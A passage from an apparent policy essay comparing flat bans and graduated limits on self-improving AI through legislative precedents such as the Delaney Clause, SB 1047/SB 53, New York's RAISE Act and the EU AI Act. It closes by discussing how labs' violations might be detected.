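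The Center for Genetics and Society blames the cloning ban's failure mostly on abortion politics and the biotechnology lobby, so the case is limited evidence about simplicity. No issue in AI policy divides the parties as abortion does, and a future Senate might compromise more easily. But the cloning case shows that a ban can fail to become law even when nearly everyone agrees on its central case, if its supporters disagree about what else it should cover. Supporters of a ban on self-improving AI could split in the same way, with some wanting to stop only unsupervised agents and others wanting to stop agents under review as well.

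### How SB 1047 became SB 53

Graduated limits give negotiators more numbers and conditions to change than simple bans do. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Wiener weakened it that August after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes. Calvin, who wrote it, was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, so his description is sympathetic.

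The amended bill no longer created a new agency. The state could seek civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk, so a developer that skipped its precautions without causing either would pay nothing. Developers had to record their specific tests before releasing a model instead of before training it. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. A developer can take the care a sensible company would take and still be unable to give any assurance that its model is safe. Some amendments strengthened the bill, including a duty to publish safety plans and binding rules for auditors.

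Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A flat ban has no size threshold, so it would escape that criticism. But Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, doubted that this was Newsom's real reason and thought a broader bill would have been more likely to be vetoed.

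Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 in 2025 supports Mowshowitz's view. SB 53 also applies only to the largest models, so if his main worry had been small models, he would have had the same reason to veto it. It differs from SB 1047 mostly in demanding less of companies. It doesn't require independent audits or forbid companies to release a dangerous model. City & State (2025), a New York politics magazine, reports that even this milder bill was changed significantly at the request of AI developers before it passed.

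### What New York's RAISE Act lost

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with stronger terms than California's SB 53. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text with language almost identical to SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. Lobbyists for technology companies had argued that states should have uniform rules. The concessions that the industry had won in California thus became the starting point in New York.

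Hochul signed the original text that month on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by a law firm that advises technology companies, compares the two:

| | Original Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No restriction |
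| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |

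The maximum fine for a first violation fell from about 2% of annual revenue to about 0.2% for the smallest company covered by the main duties, one with revenue of just over $500 million. For larger companies, the fine is an even smaller share of revenue. The Act also does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The bill's sponsors did secure stronger rules on incident reporting than Hochul had first offered, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office can write further rules, and companies must regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. Those summaries could give officials some warning about automated AI research, though the Act doesn't let them stop it.

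Graduated limits therefore didn't resist weakening any better than the European ban. New York kept the law's name but reduced the fines by 90% and removed the audits. Bans also look more vulnerable than reporting duties. The only part of the original Act that prohibited releasing a model was removed, while the reporting duties survived and in places became stricter. Companies will accept reporting duties more readily than a rule that can stop a product.

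But New York still has a law, with an office to enforce it and a list of duties that later legislators can extend. Supporters of the broad American cloning ban offered a moratorium but would not exempt research cloning, and they did not get a law.

### Whether simplicity protects a ban

Campaigners are right that people can easily see an exception to a flat ban. Anyone can understand "except when police are looking for a terrorist", whereas few voters would notice a change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" or know that it mattered. In open votes on facial recognition and cloning, legislators rejected exceptions in Strasbourg and twice in the House of Representatives, which suggests that public scrutiny helps bans survive.

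Visibility helps much less once negotiators bargain in private. European negotiators restored in December the exceptions that Parliament had rejected in June, and most citizens could read the result only after the deal was done. Visibility can even work against a ban if the exception is attractive, because a politician can more easily explain a vote to help police find a missing child than a vote to stop them. The equivalent for self-improving AI might be an exemption for cancer research. It would be visible and very popular, and a lab could use it to build a more capable general-purpose model, arguing that such a model would be good at biology.

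Once supporters of a ban accept a first exception, they can no longer argue that the activity is always unacceptable and have to explain why other purposes don't justify it too. In Europe, the debate moved from whether police should have live facial recognition to which crimes justified it. But a ban that loses its simplicity doesn't necessarily keep weakening until nothing is left. The European bargaining stopped at 16 crimes, although several governments had wanted more.

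On this evidence, simplicity helps a ban win an open vote and gives its supporters a strong opening position, but it offers little protection in the negotiations that follow. Campaigners for a ban on self-improving AI would do better to decide in advance which changes they could accept. A size threshold would weaken the ban only slightly while a few large labs do most of the research. They could also accept a waiver that needs a vote of Congress for each project, because no single official could then end the ban. They would do better to refuse a definition limited to research without any human involvement, since it would allow nearly everything the labs now do.

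Supporters of a ban also need to decide what to do if it falls a few votes short. California legislators could face that choice with McNerney's moratorium and Becker's graduated limits. Supporters of the moratorium could vote for Becker's bill as second best, or reject it, as Brownback rejected the narrow cloning ban. Waiting did little harm to Brownback's cause because no laboratory was close to producing a cloned child, but AI labs would go on automating their research while the legislature was deadlocked.

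## Whether a flat ban lasts longer than graduated limits once in force

The campaigners' fifth claim is that a flat ban lasts longer than graduated limits, because voters, journalists and a lab's own staff can see when somebody breaks or loosens it. Suppose an official later wants to relax the law. If it forbids large labs to use AI to develop more capable AI, the official has to ask for an exception, which newspapers can report. If it instead requires a licence once AI does 45% of a lab's research, the official can raise the figure to 60% in a technical notice that few people will read.

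The counterclaim is that a flat ban will fail because it can't be adjusted. Once it starts to forbid things that people value or that do no harm, officials will avoid enforcing it, companies will challenge it in court, or legislators will repeal it. Under graduated limits, an agency could change the threshold and keep the rest of the law.

Bans on AI are too new to show whether a flat ban lasts longer than graduated limits. The Delaney Clause, a US ban on cancer-causing food additives, has been in force since 1958.

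### A flat ban on carcinogens in food

In 1958 Congress was writing a law that would make companies prove a food additive safe before selling it. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, wanted the law to ban additives that cause cancer, in any amount. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recently allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Delaney testified that this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked" (quoted in *Les v. Reilly*, Ninth Circuit, 1992).

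The clause bars officials from approving any additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", or one that causes cancer in other appropriate tests. It sets no minimum dose. In 1960 Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colourings.

The rule was as easy to explain as "AI may not build AI", and it had a scientific argument behind it. The health secretary, Arthur Flemming, told Congress in 1960 that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a substance that causes cancer, so officials had no basis for using their judgement. Ban RSI's organisers make a similar argument when they say nobody knows where superhuman AI begins.

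The ban had gaps from the start. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, points out that it didn't cover pesticides on raw crops or uses of substances that the government had approved before 1958. Merrill was the FDA's chief lawyer in the 1970s and took part in some of the decisions the article describes.

### How better chemistry widened the ban

The ban's wording stayed the same, but it applied to more residues as chemists learned to detect smaller amounts. Until 1955, chemists usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. When FDA researchers tested 120 foods between 1980 and 1982, they found 60 chemicals, 39 of them at levels below that limit, which chemists in 1955 would probably have missed.

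Toxicologists were also finding more carcinogens. In 1957 a scientist at the National Cancer Institute could name only four direct food additives and eight colourings as possible causes of cancer. By 1984 the institute had tested about 200 chemicals in eight years and judged 60% of them carcinogenic, although it may have chosen more suspect chemicals to test. Other researchers found natural carcinogens in grilled meat and mouldy peanuts.

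The FDA began to look for ways around the clause. It decided that PCBs, cancer-causing industrial chemicals that were getting into fish from polluted rivers, weren't "food additives" because they served no purpose in food. It also approved selenium in animal feed, reasoning that selenium caused tumours only at doses high enough to damage the liver. Merrill found that the FDA had relied on the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food. But companies rarely asked to use additives that had caused cancer in animals, and the ban may have been one reason.

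A ban on self-improving AI could widen in the same way. Ten years after it passed, ordinary spreadsheets, search tools and chip-design programs might all contain AI, so an engineer could hardly work at a lab without breaking the law. An agency would then be tempted to decide, as the FDA did with PCBs, that the ban doesn't cover some AI.

### Saccharin

In March 1977 the FDA moved to ban saccharin, the only artificial sweetener still approved in the United States. Some rats in Canadian tests had developed bladder cancer after eating it in large doses. Time reported that a person would have had to drink at least 800 cans of diet soda a day to match those doses. Shoppers rushed to stock up, and in some congressional offices two of every three letters and calls were about saccharin.

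Congress could have replaced the flat ban with a limit on risk, but a Senate aide told Time that members dreaded having to vote on "how much cancer is to be allowed in food". Congress left the clause unchanged and passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which required a warning label and stopped the FDA from restricting saccharin for 18 months on the basis of existing studies. The act passed the Senate 87 to 7 and the House 375 to 23. Congress blocked the ban eight times in all, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *The sweet life*, and the FDA formally gave up in 1991.

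The aide's remark is good evidence for the campaigners, because it suggests that the clause's simplicity made legislators afraid to change its wording. But saccharin stayed in diet soda despite that wording. Congress could treat a popular AI coding tool the same way, leaving the ban on the books and renewing an exemption every 18 months.

A more flexible rule might not have avoided the crisis, though. Additives also have to pass a general safety test, and Merrill notes that the FDA had never thought this test let it weigh a product's benefits either. If saccharin posed a significant risk, the FDA would have had to ban it under that test too.

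### The courts refuse an exception for tiny risks

In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, even though both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA argued that the law didn't apply to trivial risks, and said it would generally disregard any lifetime risk below one in a million. That threshold would have turned the flat ban on cancer-causing dyes into a graduated limit without a vote in Congress.

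The United States then had about 240 million people. If all of them had used the orange dye throughout their lives, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.01. For the red dye it would have been about 27, and for a chemical at the FDA's proposed limit it would have been 240. So the exception would have covered both a dye that would almost certainly harm no one and chemicals that might kill people if enough people used them.

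The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial and recognized that the ban might make people less safe, because a manufacturer might replace a dye that carried a tiny cancer risk with one that was more dangerous in some other way. But the court decided "with some reluctance" that Congress had meant the clause to be rigid and that only Congress could relax it.

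Public Citizen had a strong case because the FDA had published a finding that the dyes caused cancer in animals, and under a flat ban that finding was enough. Under a risk threshold, the group would have had to challenge the agency's calculations, including its assumptions about how much make-up people wear. An advantage of flat rules is that outsiders can enforce them without matching the agency's expertise.

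Five years later, the Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to four pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found that they caused cancer but allowed them in processed foods such as raisins and tomato products because it considered the risk negligible. The court set aside the EPA's decision.

### Pesticides and Red No. 3

That ruling enforced an odd set of rules. A farmer could legally use a cancer-causing pesticide on grapes, within limits, and the residue could remain in raisins if it was no more concentrated than the law allowed on grapes. If drying concentrated it beyond that level, the Delaney Clause banned it from raisins altogether. The EPA's policy was then to withdraw permission for the raw grapes as well. According to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, the EPA proposed to end the processed-food uses named in the court case but did not immediately revoke the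 matching permissions for raw food.

In 1996 Congress removed pesticides from the clause and required a reasonable certainty of no harm for both raw and processed food. The House voted 417 to 0, and the Senate agreed unanimously. Cross (1997), in *The Consequences of Consensus*, explains that Congress acted largely because of the problems the clause had caused with pesticides. The new standard was weaker in some ways, but it also required the EPA to allow an extra margin of safety for children.

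As the campaigners would expect, people noticed when Congress loosened the Delaney Clause, a famous flat ban. But several newspapers wrongly reported that Congress was abolishing the clause, which still applied to other additives and to colourings.

The clause's most recent major use involved Red No. 3, a dye that gives sweets and icing a bright red colour. In 1990 the FDA stopped its use in cosmetics such as lipstick because rats had developed thyroid tumours, but the dye remained legal in food for decades. Consumer groups petitioned the FDA in 2022, and California passed its own ban, according to Haynes Boone's *Citing No Risk to Humans, FDA Revokes Authorization of Color Additive* (2025).

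The FDA finally revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines in January 2025. It attributed the tumours to a hormonal mechanism specific to rats (Federal Register, 2025). The agency considered them "of limited relevance to humans" (quoted in Akin Gump's *In Waning Days of the Current Administration, FDA Announces Red No. 3*), but concluded that the law required it to revoke the approval. Food companies have until January 2027 to comply, and drug companies until January 2028.

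Merrill predicted in 1988 that the FDA would keep finding ways to spare additives with very small risks, and mentioned Red No. 3 as a possible example. But the clause has now lasted 68 years, and it still forces the FDA to ban substances that the agency doesn't think are dangerous.

But the general safety test for food additives comes from the same 1958 law and has lasted just as long, so the clause's age doesn't show that flat rules outlive flexible ones. The clause also wasn't always enforced while it was in force, since Red No. 3 stayed in food for 35 years after the FDA had acted on evidence that it caused cancer in rats.

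### The European Union's delay and its new ban

EU legislators delayed graduated AI rules and added a ban on nudification tools in the same law. The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing. Many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which postponed them by up to 16 months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Parliament had proposed the same dates in March, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

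The Omnibus also banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban followed worldwide anger over such images made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps and AI systems*.

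This is weaker evidence for flat bans than it looks, because the two sets of rules had very different opponents. Hardly any politician wants to defend nudification apps, whereas the high-risk duties would impose costs on ordinary companies across Europe. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the Omnibus as a way to make European business more competitive. A ban on self-improving AI would face similar economic objections, so it could be delayed like the high-risk duties.

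Legislators debated the delay openly for months and wrote the new dates into the law, so the case doesn't support the claim that people fail to notice when graduated rules weaken. It does suggest that companies can win more time even under public scrutiny.

The new ban is not completely flat either, although Michael McNamara, who helped steer the Omnibus through Parliament, called it an "outright ban" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that it covers both systems sold for making such images and systems sold without "reasonable safety measures" to prevent them. A regulator can easily apply the first part to an app that advertises nude pictures, but for a general chatbot such as Grok, somebody has to decide how many safety measures are reasonable.

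### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, implied a simple promise that the company would stop developing and deploying a more dangerous model if it couldn't make the model acceptably safe. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Politics had turned against regulation, so governments weren't stepping in as the company had hoped. And one company couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who argued that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

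Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded safety promises from AI labs were worthless. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They still thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

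The old pledge was also less flat than it sounded. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. A rule can seem simple because few people have read its exceptions. Many people apparently believed this pledge was unconditional, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

The same revision loosened Anthropic's rules on self-improvement. If a model could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, the old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy keeps only a later threshold, the doubled pace of progress that Anthropic calls dramatic acceleration. When a model reaches it, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which the company says are not hard commitments.

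Semafor's report led with the pause, which anyone could understand, while readers needed a specialist analysis to learn what had happened to the research threshold. That supports the campaigners' claim about visibility, but the publicity saved neither the pledge to pause nor the threshold.

A law would remove some of the pressure that Anthropic described, because it would bind the company's American competitors too. But it wouldn't bind Chinese labs or make the tests any clearer. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have had such serious consequences. A law could make this problem worse, since managers who faced 20 years in prison would have a much stronger reason not to declare a crossing.

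Changes to graduated limits can be made easier to track. Anthropic revised its policy three more times between April and May 2026, and its policy page has a marked-up copy showing what changed each time. A law could require an agency to publish a similar comparison, with a short explanation, whenever it moved a threshold. Journalists would still have to read the comparison, but they wouldn't have to find the change themselves.

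### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could also override a state ban. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an order can't repeal them. The bipartisan House framework of June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years. None of these efforts has produced a federal law overriding state laws, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act still stand.

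A federal override of state AI laws could wipe out both flat bans and graduated limits, so a ban's simplicity offers it little protection. The first proposed override, which would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, was itself close to a flat ban. Its simplicity may have helped defeat it, because governors and legislators of both parties could see at once what they would lose. The three-year version is harder to campaign against because it is part of a wider set of federal rules.

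### Breaches inside a company

Outsiders could check compliance with the Delaney Clause by examining the product, an advantage that a ban on self-improving AI would lack. Anyone with a laboratory could buy a can of diet soda and test it for saccharin. Victims and journalists can also see what a nudification app produces. But a model that AI agents trained can look exactly like one that people trained, so the evidence of a breach would be in records on the AI lab's own servers.

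The campaigners' visibility argument is therefore much stronger for changes to the law than for violations of it. Newspapers could report that Congress had added an exception, but they couldn't easily discover that a lab was ignoring the ban. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's staff and records, could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

A lab's staff are in a better position to notice violations, and a flat ban would make violations easier to recognize. An engineer who saw agents training a new model would know that this broke a flat ban, but probably couldn't tell whether AI's share of the lab's research had crossed a threshold. Suppose 500 employees can see a violation, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If only 20 employees can see it, the chance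 falls to about 18%. These figures are only illustrative, since real employees influence one another. But a lab needs fewer people as it automates more of its research, so the most serious violations could have the fewest witnesses.

Obeying the ban would also mean giving up much more. The D.C. Circuit thought Congress had accepted an absolute rule for dyes partly because it saw little value in them. Delaney had said that colourings had no value except "so-called eye appeal". Automated research is worth a great deal to AI labs and their investors, and perhaps to patients waiting for new medicines. A ban on it would face the kind of pressure that saved saccharin, probably from the first day.

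A secret violation of a ban on self-improving AI could do far more harm than a wrongly approved dye. The FDA could withdraw the dye later, and Congress could fix a bad rule after a few years. If campaigners are right about self-improving AI, a lab that broke the ban might create a system that nobody could control, and enforcing the ban afterward would not help. This is a good reason to make the ban strict and to judge it by whether inspectors would catch a violation in time, rather than by how long its wording lasts.

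Public Citizen could enforce the Delaney Clause because the FDA published its findings and the courts let outsiders challenge its decisions. A ban on self-improving AI would need substitutes for that public evidence, such as auditors inside the labs, records of what each agent did, and legal protection for employees who report violations. Graduated limits would need the same things. With those records, auditors could also measure AI's share of the research, which would make it much harder to move or cross a threshold unnoticed.
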